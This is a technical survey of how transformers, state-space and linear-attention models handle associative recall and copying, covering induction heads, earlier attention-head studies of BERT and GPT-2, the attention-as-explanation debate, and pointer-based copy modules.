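A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. State-space models are recurrent networks with a fixed-size state and simple updates that make them fast to train. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why these models predicted text less well than transformers. They built two small tests, citing Olsson and colleagues' claims about in-context learning.

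Their "induction head" test has sequences of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 20. A special marker appears once within the sequence and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed the marker the first time. Their associative recall test has sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 10, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", where the answer is 2. They tested models with two layers, including their own design, H3 (accuracy in per cent):

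| Model | "Induction head" test | Associative recall test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The "induction head" test has a misleading name. Its marker is always the same token, so a model can pass by learning to store whatever follows that token, without comparing arbitrary tokens. The associative recall test is closer to what an induction head does, because any of the keys may be the query.

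H3 also has a close counterpart to the previous-token head. One part of the layer shifts its input by one step, so the key is available when the value arrives. A multiplication lets the value through only if the token before it was the right key. Another part stores the value, and a second multiplication outputs it when the key appears again. H3 had a perplexity of 21.0 on web text, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.9 for S4D. A hybrid with two attention layers reached 19.6.

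### Multi-query recall and real text

The good scores on small tests hid a large gap between attention and attention-free models. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 language models on the Pile, a large collection of text. It singled out tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same context but rare in the training data, such as "Rice" in a second mention of "Tim Rice". These made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap in loss between the two kinds of model. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, while Hyena, an attention-free model with 1.4 billion, had 3.43.

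They blamed the tests for asking about only one key, at a fixed place, with fewer than 50 different tokens. They replaced them with multi-query associative recall, which applies the induction rule at every position. If the current token has appeared before, the model has to output the token that came after it. For "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" followed by the queries A, C, F, E and B, the answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The benchmark has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Two-layer attention models solved it with vectors of 64 numbers at every length up to 512 tokens. The attention-free models needed vectors with at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens to get above 90% accuracy.

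The group then added attention back to three layers of BaseConv, a simple attention-free model. In one version, attention worked only at tokens that had already appeared in the text, which is where an induction head could find a match. All the models in the table have about 360 million parameters, and the figures are perplexities:

| Model | Repeated rare pairs | Other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
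| Attention | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| H3 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| RWKV, a recurrent model | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| BaseConv | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| BaseConv, attention at random tokens | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| BaseConv, attention at repeated tokens | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| BaseConv, attention at all tokens | 1.95 | 8.91 |

RWKV was slightly better than attention on ordinary tokens and much worse on repeated pairs. Adding attention at repeated tokens closed most of the gap between BaseConv and attention, but adding the same amount at random tokens didn't help.

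### The limit on fixed-size memory

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that no model with a fixed-size state can copy arbitrarily long texts. Once it has read the text, it can rely only on its state. If the state has |S| possible values, the model can produce at most |S| different copies, but there are Dᴸ possible strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D. For a random string,

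$$P(\text{exact copy})\le\frac{|S|}{D^{L}}$$

A state with fewer than L log₂D − 1 bits therefore fails more than half the time. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar limit for multi-query recall in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*. The number of bits in the state has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. Transformers avoid the problem only because their memory grows with the text.

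Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by finding where the last n tokens appear in the source and outputting the token that follows. This is an induction circuit that matches n tokens instead of one. It fails only if some run of n tokens occurs twice in the source. For a random string of L tokens drawn from an alphabet of size D, the probability of this is below L²/Dⁿ, which is less than 0.8% for 300 random letters and n = 5.

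In practice, the limit is often high. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so Jelassi and colleagues also ran experiments. To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, transformers with 160 million parameters needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, a state-space model of the same size. An LSTM with 40 million parameters didn't learn the task. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, a transformer with the position encoding from their proof copied strings of 1,000 tokens almost perfectly, while Mamba and the LSTM failed on strings only a little longer than those in training.

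When the key came before the text, models with a fixed-size state could look for it as they read, and they handled long inputs perfectly. When the key came after the text, they would have had to store the whole text, and they did poorly on inputs longer than those in training.

Pretrained models have the same weakness. Jelassi and colleagues put a phone book in the prompt and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although Mamba models generally have slightly better perplexity at a given size. In the 2024 comparison by Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters scored 73.2% on a test of extracting information from documents, and a Mamba model scored 12.9%. On common-sense questions with short inputs, their scores differed by less than a point.

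### Recurrent and hybrid models in 2026

Many recent recurrent models use linear attention, which drops the softmax. The model can then add up the products of keys and values in one matrix as it reads, much as fast weights add up products of hidden states. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained four such models and a softmax transformer, each with about 340 million parameters. On most tokens the losses differed by at most 0.04 nats, but on repeated rare pairs the linear models' losses were 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the transformer's.

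The gap was largest when the task called for prefix matching. When a rare token appeared for the second time, at least 512 tokens after the first, and followed the same token as before, the linear models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than softmax attention's. So softmax attention gave the correct token about 1.7 to 2.3 times as much probability. When the preceding token was different, the gap was only 0.02 to 0.20 nats. *Memory by Design* (2026), which compared newer recurrent designs, also found attention strongest at recall.

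Lack of memory doesn't explain this. A linear model could recall about one pair for every 32 numbers in its state. A single layer of DeltaNet, which corrects what it has stored under a key instead of adding to it, learned to retrieve 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. Yet a full DeltaNet language model was poor at copying. Given a passage of 2,048 tokens followed by its repetition, it predicted 56% of the repeated tokens, while the transformer predicted 95.4%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did hardly better than it would have without the original passage. Fine-tuning on copying raised its accuracy to 99.8% with the same state size, but made it much worse at predicting new text.

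A milder remedy repeated some sentences in the training data and gave extra weight to tokens that long context makes easier to predict. Used in the last fifth of training, it closed the gap to the normally trained transformer on distant repeated pairs, but raised perplexity on ordinary text by about 2 points. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, found a similar effect in tiny networks. One design retrieved four pairs from among distractors with 2.1% accuracy, but reached 100% when training gradually increased the distance between pairs and query. This worked in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 without the gradual increase.

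Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with some attention. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B a short list or dictionary, then deleted either the attention layers' keys and values or the recurrent state before asking about an item. The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy with only the keys and values, but their accuracy fell to zero with only the recurrent state. Part of the drop could be because the models were never trained with one kind of memory missing. But when the researchers combined the keys and values from one context with the recurrent state from another, the models gave the value from the first context in the language requested in the second in at least 99% of cases. Since purely recurrent models can retrieve some items, hybrids have probably learned to rely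 on attention rather than the recurrent state for exact recall.

### What a high score reveals about mechanism

A network that answers correctly for new random pairs can't have memorised them or relied only on a preference for recent tokens. But its score doesn't show how it links a key to its value, or when it does the lookup. Jelassi and colleagues learned some of this by copying a run of tokens to a second place in the input string, so that the two runs were usually followed by different tokens. Their transformer performed well with duplicated runs of up to four tokens but got worse from five on, which suggests that it was matching about five tokens.

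Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford changed the activations instead. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), they trained two-layer networks on sequences such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. They replaced the first "C" with another key, which ruined the answer, and then restored the original activations at a single position between the two layers. If restoring them at "3" repairs the answer, the first layer has already moved "C" there, as a previous-token head does. If restoring them at the final "C" repairs it, the first layer has already completed the lookup. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the largest networks. Based combines linear attention with layers that mix neighbouring tokens:

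| Architecture | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention and Based used the two stages of the induction circuit. Mamba and DeltaNet did the whole lookup in the first layer, although Mamba scored nearly as high as Attention and Based. H3 had scored 99.8% on the associative recall test with a vocabulary of 10, but it failed with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192.

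The Stanford group found that in Mamba's first layer, a short convolution, which mixes each position with the three before it, usually moved the key's information past the value to the next key, and the recurrent part did the retrieval. They also call this induction, a loose use of the term, because the information doesn't end up at the token that the model will output. Mamba failed the task without the convolution. Boesch and Wee also found that a convolution raised the accuracy of a gated form of DeltaNet from 52% to 98%, but a better learning rate alone raised it to 87%. The convolution may therefore help partly by making recall easier to learn, and may not be necessary for recall.

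The mechanism can also change with the task. The Stanford group made a harder version in which keys and values need not be adjacent. Mamba could learn this version without convolutions, and the same restoration test then showed that it used the same two-stage mechanism as attention. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports a related process in pretrained transformers and state-space models, in which one head summarises a segment of the input at a single token and a later head retrieves from those summaries.

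## What attention-head studies had found before 2021

Designers added pointers, caches and external memories to networks. In 2019, after the release of BERT and GPT-2, several groups studied what the ordinary attention heads in trained transformers had learned to do. Some compared what each head attends to with positions or grammar, and others removed heads to see what the model lost. Together they recorded most parts of the induction circuit, and one paper included an induction head from GPT-2, but none described the rule that induction heads follow.

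### Neighbouring words, repeated words and resting places

Jesse Vig of the Palo Alto Research Center adapted a tool that draws lines from each token to the tokens it attends to. In *Deconstructing BERT* (2019), he used it on the smaller version of BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. His sample text was "I went to the store. At the store, I bought fresh strawberries." Some heads attended to the next word, some to the previous word, and some to identical or related words. For example, "store" in the second sentence attended to "store" in the first. In another pattern, the word pieces "straw" and "berries" attended to each other. Vig compared reading such pictures to a Rorschach test and called his interpretations preliminary.

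Vig then turned to GPT-2 small, a decoder-only model that also has 144 heads. In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), he identified layer 2, head 2 (counting from zero) as a previous-token head. Other heads picked out the items in a list or linked an acronym to the phrase it stands for. Many put nearly all their attention on the first token of the text. Vig suggested that they do this when the text doesn't contain what they respond to. Induction heads also do this when there is no match.

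Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured BERT's attention patterns over 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each up to 128 tokens long. Four heads put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a piece of text. If attention were spread evenly, two separators in a 128-token passage would receive only 1/64 of it.

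Clark and colleagues suspected that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. To support this, they calculated how much the loss would change if the attention weights changed slightly, and found that from layer 5 on, changing the attention to the separator would have had very little effect. They doubted that the separator collects information about the whole passage for other heads to read, because the separators attended almost entirely to themselves and each other.

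### Heads that follow grammar

Most of these studies were more interested in grammar than in repetition. In a dependency analysis, each word except the main one depends on another word in the sentence. In "She read the book", "book" depends on "read" as its direct object, and "the" depends on "book" as its determiner. Clark and colleagues took the word to which a head attends most as its guess for a grammatical partner, and compared these guesses with the annotations in the Penn Treebank. Their baseline always guessed the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word. For each relation, the table shows the accuracy of the best head and the best fixed distance, in per cent:

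| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Individual heads specialise in certain relations, but none handles grammar as a whole. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier to combine the attention weights of all the heads with information about the words. For 77% of words, it correctly identified which other word they depended on grammatically.

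"What Does BERT Look At?" (Clark et al., 2019) found an attention head in BERT that links different mentions of the same person or thing. The head picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that picks the nearest mention with the same main word. It also seems to match synonyms, so it is a looser form of same-word attention.

Htut, Phang, Bordia and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, reached similar conclusions for BERT and RoBERTa, a related model. They inferred grammatical links from the attention weights both by taking each word's largest weight and by building the highest-scoring tree over the whole sentence. Some heads recovered particular relations much better than the baselines did. No head parsed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline, and further training on two language tasks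 made little difference. Htut and colleagues warned that attention weights may not reveal much of what such models know about syntax.

All of this evidence is correlational. It shows that attention lines up with grammar, but not that the model uses the head for grammar. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, provide a good example of how misleading such a match can be. They calculated the share of each GPT-2 head's attention that connects grammatically linked tokens:

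$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{i,j}\,\mathrm{dep}(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{i,j}}$$

Here α_(i,j) is the attention from token i to token j, and dep(i,j) is 1 if the two are grammatically linked and 0 otherwise. Layer 4, head 11 had the highest score in the model, 0.42. But it is a previous-token head whose attention hardly changes with the content of the text. It scores well because 42% of neighbouring token pairs in the sample were grammatically linked.

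In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted attention patterns by shape and found the same few shapes repeated across BERT's heads. A post on the website TOPBOTS describes the main ones. In a vertical stripe, all tokens attend to one special token. In a diagonal, tokens attend to their neighbours, and in a block, they attend almost evenly to everything. Only the remaining, heterogeneous patterns could reflect meaningful relations between words, and they made up less than half of the patterns for most of the seven language tasks studied. An induction head working on repeated text would probably have been in this category.

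### Removing heads

Removing a head gives causal evidence that it matters. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, did this with models that translate from English into Russian, German and French. They concentrated on the encoder, which has six layers of eight heads, and first sorted its most important heads into three roles:

- Positional heads attended most to the same neighbour, either the previous or the next token, at least 90% of the time.
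- Syntactic heads picked out a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on position.
- One head in the first layer attended to rare words. In models trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest word in 66% of sentences with an uncommon word, and one of the two rarest in 83%.

To find out which heads the encoder needs, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head i by a gate g_i between 0 and 1. They then continued training the encoder with a penalty for open gates:

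$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_i P(g_i\neq 0)$$

The sum is the expected number of heads still in use, and a larger λ removes more of them. The gates ended up almost fully open or closed, so in practice the method deletes some heads and keeps the rest. Removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15 points on a standard English–Russian dataset, and removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 points on subtitles.

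When 17 heads remained, they still covered all the roles. The positional and syntactic heads were removed last, which is the best evidence from this period that heads with recognisable patterns are also important to the model. But training continued during pruning, and as the number of heads fell further, roles moved between them and some positional heads began to track syntax. The experiment therefore shows which roles a retrained encoder keeps, and only indirectly what each head did in the original model.

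In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from an English–French translation model with 96 encoder heads, without retraining it. Removing a single encoder head made a statistically significant difference in only eight cases, and in four of these the translations improved. The largest drop was 0.53 points from a BLEU score of 36.05. One head was enough in most layers, but keeping only the best head in the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder lowered the score by 13.56 points.

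To remove heads from the whole model at once, they ranked them by the score

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

where ξ_h is a switch that is 1 when head h is on and 0 when it is off, and L(x) is the loss on example x. The score estimates how sensitive the loss is to the switch. In this order, they could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance noticeably suffered. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that disabling certain heads improved versions of BERT that had received extra training for particular tasks.

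A head can be useful even if removing it barely hurts the model, because another head may do the same job. Michel and colleagues were careful to call most heads redundant "given the rest of the model". The result also depends on the test text. An induction head has nothing to copy in a sentence without repetition, so removing it would look harmless there even if it mattered a lot in a long document. Michel and colleagues repeated their test on a second dataset for each model and found that the effects of removing heads correlated across datasets, but neither dataset was designed to test copying.

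More recent theory tries to explain how specialised heads and spare heads can coexist. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing a fixed number of query and key dimensions among several heads reduces interference between the relations they track, as long as each head keeps enough dimensions. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), pruning can leave roughly one head for each hidden feature of the data without much loss. The same paper found that heads became more specialised with a modified softmax that lets unneeded heads attend less.

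### How close the studies came to an induction head

Of these studies, Vig and Belinkov's paper on GPT-2 small came closest to identifying induction heads. For each head, they searched 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for those in which it attended most strongly to a single token. They reported that layer 5, head 1 "concentrates attention on individual words in repeated phrases". It attended 14.2 tokens back on average, further than any other head, and its attention was among the most concentrated. They didn't say which word of the repeated phrase it attends to, or how that word relates to the current one.

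This was almost certainly an induction head. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) lists head 1 as one of two induction heads in layer 5 of the same model, and the numbering appears to be the same. On repeated random tokens, head 1's prefix-matching score was below 0.3 when only the current token matched, but rose above 0.7 for longer matches. The researchers also took passages of real text where at least two tokens matched and replaced the earlier of the two, so that only the current token still matched. Head 1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5, the other induction head, still had 0.43.

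Head 1 therefore needs a match of at least two tokens, which is probably why Vig and Belinkov associated it with repeated phrases rather than repeated words.

In 2019 Vig and Belinkov also illustrated the other half of the circuit, a previous-token head. Their example was layer 4, head 11, the one with the misleading grammar score. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found that this head and Vig's earlier example, layer 2, head 2, feed the keys of GPT-2's induction heads. *Talking Heads* (2024) also treats the link from layer 4, head 11 to layer 5, head 5 as K-composition. Vig and Belinkov had therefore published an induction head and a previous-token head that feeds induction heads, in adjacent layers of the same model, without connecting the two.

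In another of their examples, layer 10, head 10 attends from acronyms to the phrases they abbreviate. GPT-2 splits the acronym in "Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA)" into "AM" and "SA". At "AM", the head attended to "Safety", the word whose first letter comes next. Vig and Belinkov noted that the head seems to attend to the part of the phrase that helps predict the next piece of the acronym. This step to the next item makes the pattern very close to the induction rule, but the head matches letters to the words they stand for, not two occurrences of the same token.

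Vig described a third candidate in a post that TOPBOTS republished. GPT-2 had written that "Jesse Vig is the son of an evangelical preacher named James Vig". At "James", one head attended to the earlier "Vig", which GPT-2 generated next. An induction head also attends to the token about to be repeated, but it finds that token by prefix matching, which couldn't have worked here because "James" had not appeared before. When Vig changed "son" to "colleague", the head barely attended to his surname, whereas an ordinary induction head's attention wouldn't depend on whether the two men were related.

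None of these studies described a head that attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. An isolated description may exist elsewhere in the large literature on attention. What they did record is still a substantial part of the circuit:

| Part of the circuit | Earlier record | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token head | Vig, Clark and colleagues, Voita and colleagues | Its use by a later head for matching |
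| Attention to an earlier copy of the same word | Vig, in BERT | The step to the following word |
| Resting place when there is no match | Vig, Clark and colleagues | Its connection to copying |
| Step to the next item | Vig and Belinkov, for acronyms | Matching on arbitrary tokens |
| Attention within repeated phrases | Vig and Belinkov | Which word receives attention, and why |

Attention from a word to an earlier occurrence of the same word is used mainly in pointer arithmetic, because the standard circuit doesn't need any head to attend from the later "Zor" to the earlier one.

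The table has no row for the OV circuit because these studies mostly looked at where heads attend. Vig and Belinkov observed that GPT-2's attention often falls on words that help predict the next token, but didn't test whether a head copies those words into the prediction.

### Why the pattern was easy to miss

An induction head stands out only when the text repeats itself. Vig's standard example for GPT-2, "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", has no repeated phrase for such a head to continue. Vig and Belinkov used single sentences averaging 27.7 tokens, and they excluded attention to the first token because it was uninformative. This made up 57% of all attention on average, and more than 97% for some heads. They suggested that future work study song lyrics and much longer texts, which would have contained many more repetitions.

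Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* shows that induction heads are much easier to find with suitable text. He found them in about 40 openly available models by running a prefix-matching test on repeated random tokens. But thinking of this test requires a specific hypothesis, and in 2019 researchers were mostly looking for linguistic structure. Scoring heads on how well they pick out subjects or direct objects doesn't reveal which ones follow repetition.

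The choice of model also mattered. A head that predicts the next token is less useful in BERT, a masked language model. Vig's sample text for BERT repeated the pair "the store", but the heads he showed connected "store" to "store". Voita and colleagues assigned roles only to heads in the translation encoder, which has the whole source sentence available. An induction head would fit better in the decoder's self-attention, which they said functions mainly as a language model for the translation. They counted how many decoder heads survived pruning but didn't classify them. Their sentences were also short, averaging 24 tokens in the standard dataset and 8 in the subtitles.

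Many heads have several roles, so it is easy to identify one and overlook another. Vig and Belinkov reported that most GPT-2 heads captured more than one type of pattern. Kissane and colleagues later inspected all 144 heads and estimated that about 90% have at least two unrelated roles. For example, layer 10, head 2 copies digits from earlier in the text and also helps complete web addresses.

Finally, researchers examined heads one at a time. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) displayed the individual numbers in a head's queries and keys as well as its attention pattern. Vig used this display to find that one GPT-2 head attends less to more distant tokens, largely regardless of their content, and to identify the few numbers responsible. But the display doesn't show how the keys were computed. For an induction head, it could show that the key at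 "Blick" matches the query at "Zor", but not that an earlier head had put "Zor" into that key.

### The "attention is not explanation" debate

Researchers were also arguing in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace started the debate with "Attention is not Explanation", which studied simple recurrent networks with attention, such as ones that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The paper questioned the assumption that if such a network puts most of its attention on "brilliant", that word is the reason it classified the review as positive.

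Jain and Wallace gave two reasons for doubt. Attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, including gradient-based ones, as *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) recounts. Jain and Wallace could also find very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. This can happen because attention averages value vectors. If two words have nearly the same value vector, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give nearly the same result as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. This is quite likely in a recurrent network, where neighbouring states often share much of their information.

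In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected to how Jain and Wallace had found the alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and changed each one freely. The network might never produce such weights itself, so their existence is weak evidence about the weights it does produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one, and that it can be one explanation without being the only one.

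The debate led to better ways of measuring attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several, including one that accounts for the size of the transformed value vectors, much as Elhage and colleagues later did. Other researchers questioned relying on attention at all, since methods for measuring each input word's importance already existed. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites an overview of the debate that found that attention's usefulness as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

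A further problem in transformers with several layers is that attention patterns can mislead when heads work together, although Elhage and colleagues argued that a head's pattern can be read directly when the head acts alone. An induction head's pattern accurately shows where the head attends, but it doesn't explain why, because it leaves out the previous-token head on which the match depends. This problem differs from Jain and Wallace's objection, which was that different weights might have led to the same prediction.

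Removing heads one at a time doesn't solve this either. If removing a previous-token head makes predictions worse, an induction head may depend on its output, or the previous token may be useful in its own right. To tell these apart, researchers have to interfere with the connection between the two heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* did this for GPT-2 with path patching, which changes only what one head passes to another.

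## What happens when a transformer is given an explicit copy module

If pointers and induction heads serve the same function, adding a pointer to a transformer should help much less than it helped recurrent networks, because attention can already copy. The transformer should also develop fewer induction heads. Several groups have tested the first prediction since 2019, and Godey and Artzi tested the second in October 2026.

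### Why pointers fell out of use

A pointer gave a recurrent network direct access to earlier words, but a transformer has that access in every attention layer. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a major reason why pretrained transformers rarely include pointers. *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (Liu and Lapata, 2019) joined a pretrained BERT encoder to a new transformer decoder. The resulting model had no copying mechanism, but it beat earlier news summarisers that did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying, since BERT had also learned from 3.3 billion words of other text.

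In a cleaner comparison, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained encoder-decoder families, T5 and BART, on the CNN/Daily Mail news dataset with and without the older pointer designs. The pointers changed ROUGE-1 by between −0.34 and +0.08 points, whereas the pointer-generator had added about five points to See and colleagues' recurrent summariser on the same dataset.

Bafna, Koehn and Yarowsky (2024), in *Pointer-Generator Networks for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, picked a task where copying ought to help. Closely related languages share many word pieces, so a translation model with little training data might do well to copy them. The researchers added a pointer-generator to a transformer, with the decoder's attention to the source sentence as the copying distribution, and trained it on 5,000 to 60,000 sentence pairs. The table gives the average change in BLEU over four training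 sizes:

| Languages | Share of target tokens also in the source | Change in BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish–Catalan (Wikipedia) | 0.29 | 0.0 |
| Spanish–Catalan (European Parliament) | 0.26 | +0.6 |
| French–Occitan | 0.22 | +0.5 |
| Hindi–Bhojpuri | 0.16 | −0.2 |
| Spanish–English | 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Hindi–Marathi | 0.12 | +0.8 |
| French–German | 0.10 | +0.3 |

The gains were small, and they weren't larger when the languages overlapped more or when there was less training data. On the test sentences with the most shared word pieces, the pointer lowered the score by about a point on average, though most of that drop came from Hindi–Bhojpuri, where the data were poor.

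The copy gate was high for names, numerals and shared word pieces, but strangely also for words like Spanish "quiero", which is "vull" in Catalan. Bafna and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer hid much of what the languages share. For example, it treated "propuesto" and "proposat" as two unrelated tokens, so the model couldn't copy the common stem. They also suggest that the transformer may produce shared pieces easily enough through its ordinary output layer, which would make the pointer redundant. However, this is a weak test for language modelling, because translation offers much less to copy than a long document does.

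### A gain that barely depends on pointing

Pointers improved GPT-2 slightly. When Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further, it reached a perplexity on Wikipedia of 24.28 with its ordinary output layer, 23.70 with a pointer-generator and 23.79 with a pointer sentinel. Each pointer lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats, compared with 0.13 to 0.22 nats for the pointer sentinel on LSTMs. In GPT-2 medium, the gain was below 0.01 nats.

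Chang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to a weakness of the output layer called the softmax bottleneck. The layer computes each word's logit as the dot product of the model's final vector with a fixed vector for that word. If the word vectors satisfy king + woman = queen + man, the logits must satisfy the same equation. For example, if "king" and "woman" both have a logit of 5, the logits of "queen" and "man" sum to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The model therefore can't favour "king" and "woman" over both of the others, even if the text has mentioned only "king" and "woman". A pointer can favour them because it scores positions in the text.

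To check this explanation, the group built an output layer that ignores the hidden states at earlier positions. It uses one vector to score the words that have appeared in the text and another for all other words. With a further improvement to the output layer, this version reached a perplexity of 23.56, compared with 23.43 to 23.66 for pointers and 24.08 for the ordinary softmax. Like the oldest cache models, it still needs a list of the words that have appeared, but it doesn't have to find a position to copy from.

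### Copy-Paste Language Models

Godey and Artzi trained transformers with a pointer from the start instead of adding one to a finished model. Their module sits beside the output layer, on top of the ordinary transformer layers, which they call the backbone. It computes a query and a key from the backbone's final vector at each position. As in the pointer sentinel mixture, it matches the current query with the keys and adds up the attention on positions that hold the same token, which gives a distribution over tokens, p_copy. But it can point to any position so far, not just the last 100 words.

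Two numbers control how much the pointer counts at position t. The ordinary output layer has one extra entry that stands for copying, and the probability of this entry is the copy gate, c_t. The other number, s_t, is the share of the pointer's attention that goes to a sink, a learned key that plays the same role as the sentinel. The final prediction is

$$p(v)=(1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{vocab}}(v)+\lambda_t\,p_{\text{copy}}(v),\qquad \lambda_t=c_t(1-s_t)$$

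In "Zor Blick met Ann. Zor", suppose the gate is 0.6, the sink takes 0.1 and the pointer puts 0.9 of its remaining weight on "Blick". Then λ is 0.54, and "Blick" gets a probability of at least about 0.49. If the last word were a new name with no earlier match, the sink might take 0.95, and λ would fall to 0.03. The pointer sentinel mixture uses the sentinel as its only gate, while the output layer in Godey and Artzi's design sets a gate before the pointer compares any positions, so a program can often skip the comparison.

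The pointer can select "Blick" only if its key at that position contains information about the preceding token, "Zor", which the backbone has to supply. The module can replace the induction head, but it probably still needs something like a previous-token head in the layers below it. Godey and Artzi didn't count previous-token heads.

They trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using the ordinary next-token loss and no labels for copying. Some backbones had full attention. Others had a sliding window, which limits each layer to the last 256 tokens, or a hybrid of the two. At 135 million parameters, averaged over three runs, the results were:

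| Backbone | Perplexity without the module | Perplexity with it | Drop in loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | 16.33 | 15.83 | 0.03 |
| Hybrid | 16.37 | 15.84 | 0.03 |
| Sliding window | 16.89 | 16.02 | 0.05 |

The module helped most where the backbone couldn't reach distant text. In one test, models with 1.7 billion parameters had to find a seven-digit number hidden in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The module raised the sliding-window model's accuracy from 14.3% to 99.4%, but raised the full-attention model's only from 49.7% to 54.8%. This fits the view that a pointer and long-range attention can do the same job.

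The form of the pointer made little difference. With full attention, a separate gate like the pointer-generator's gave a perplexity of 15.94 and a shared softmax like CopyNet's gave 15.88, compared with 15.85 for the new design in the same runs. The position-free method from Chang and colleagues, simplified for this comparison, did worse, at 16.25. Pointing to positions therefore seems to matter more when a model trains with the pointer from the beginning.

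### Fewer induction heads, better copying

To test whether the copy module substitutes for induction heads, Godey and Artzi gave the 1.7-billion-parameter models a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. They counted a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score was above 0.3. At a total length of 128 tokens, the backbones with the module had 4 such heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

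The full-attention and hybrid models with the module also copied better, predicting the repeat almost perfectly at every length tested. The ordinary models got worse as the distance grew. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats on the repeat, even though it was trained on texts twice that long. Guessing evenly among all tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the model must often have given high probability to wrong tokens.

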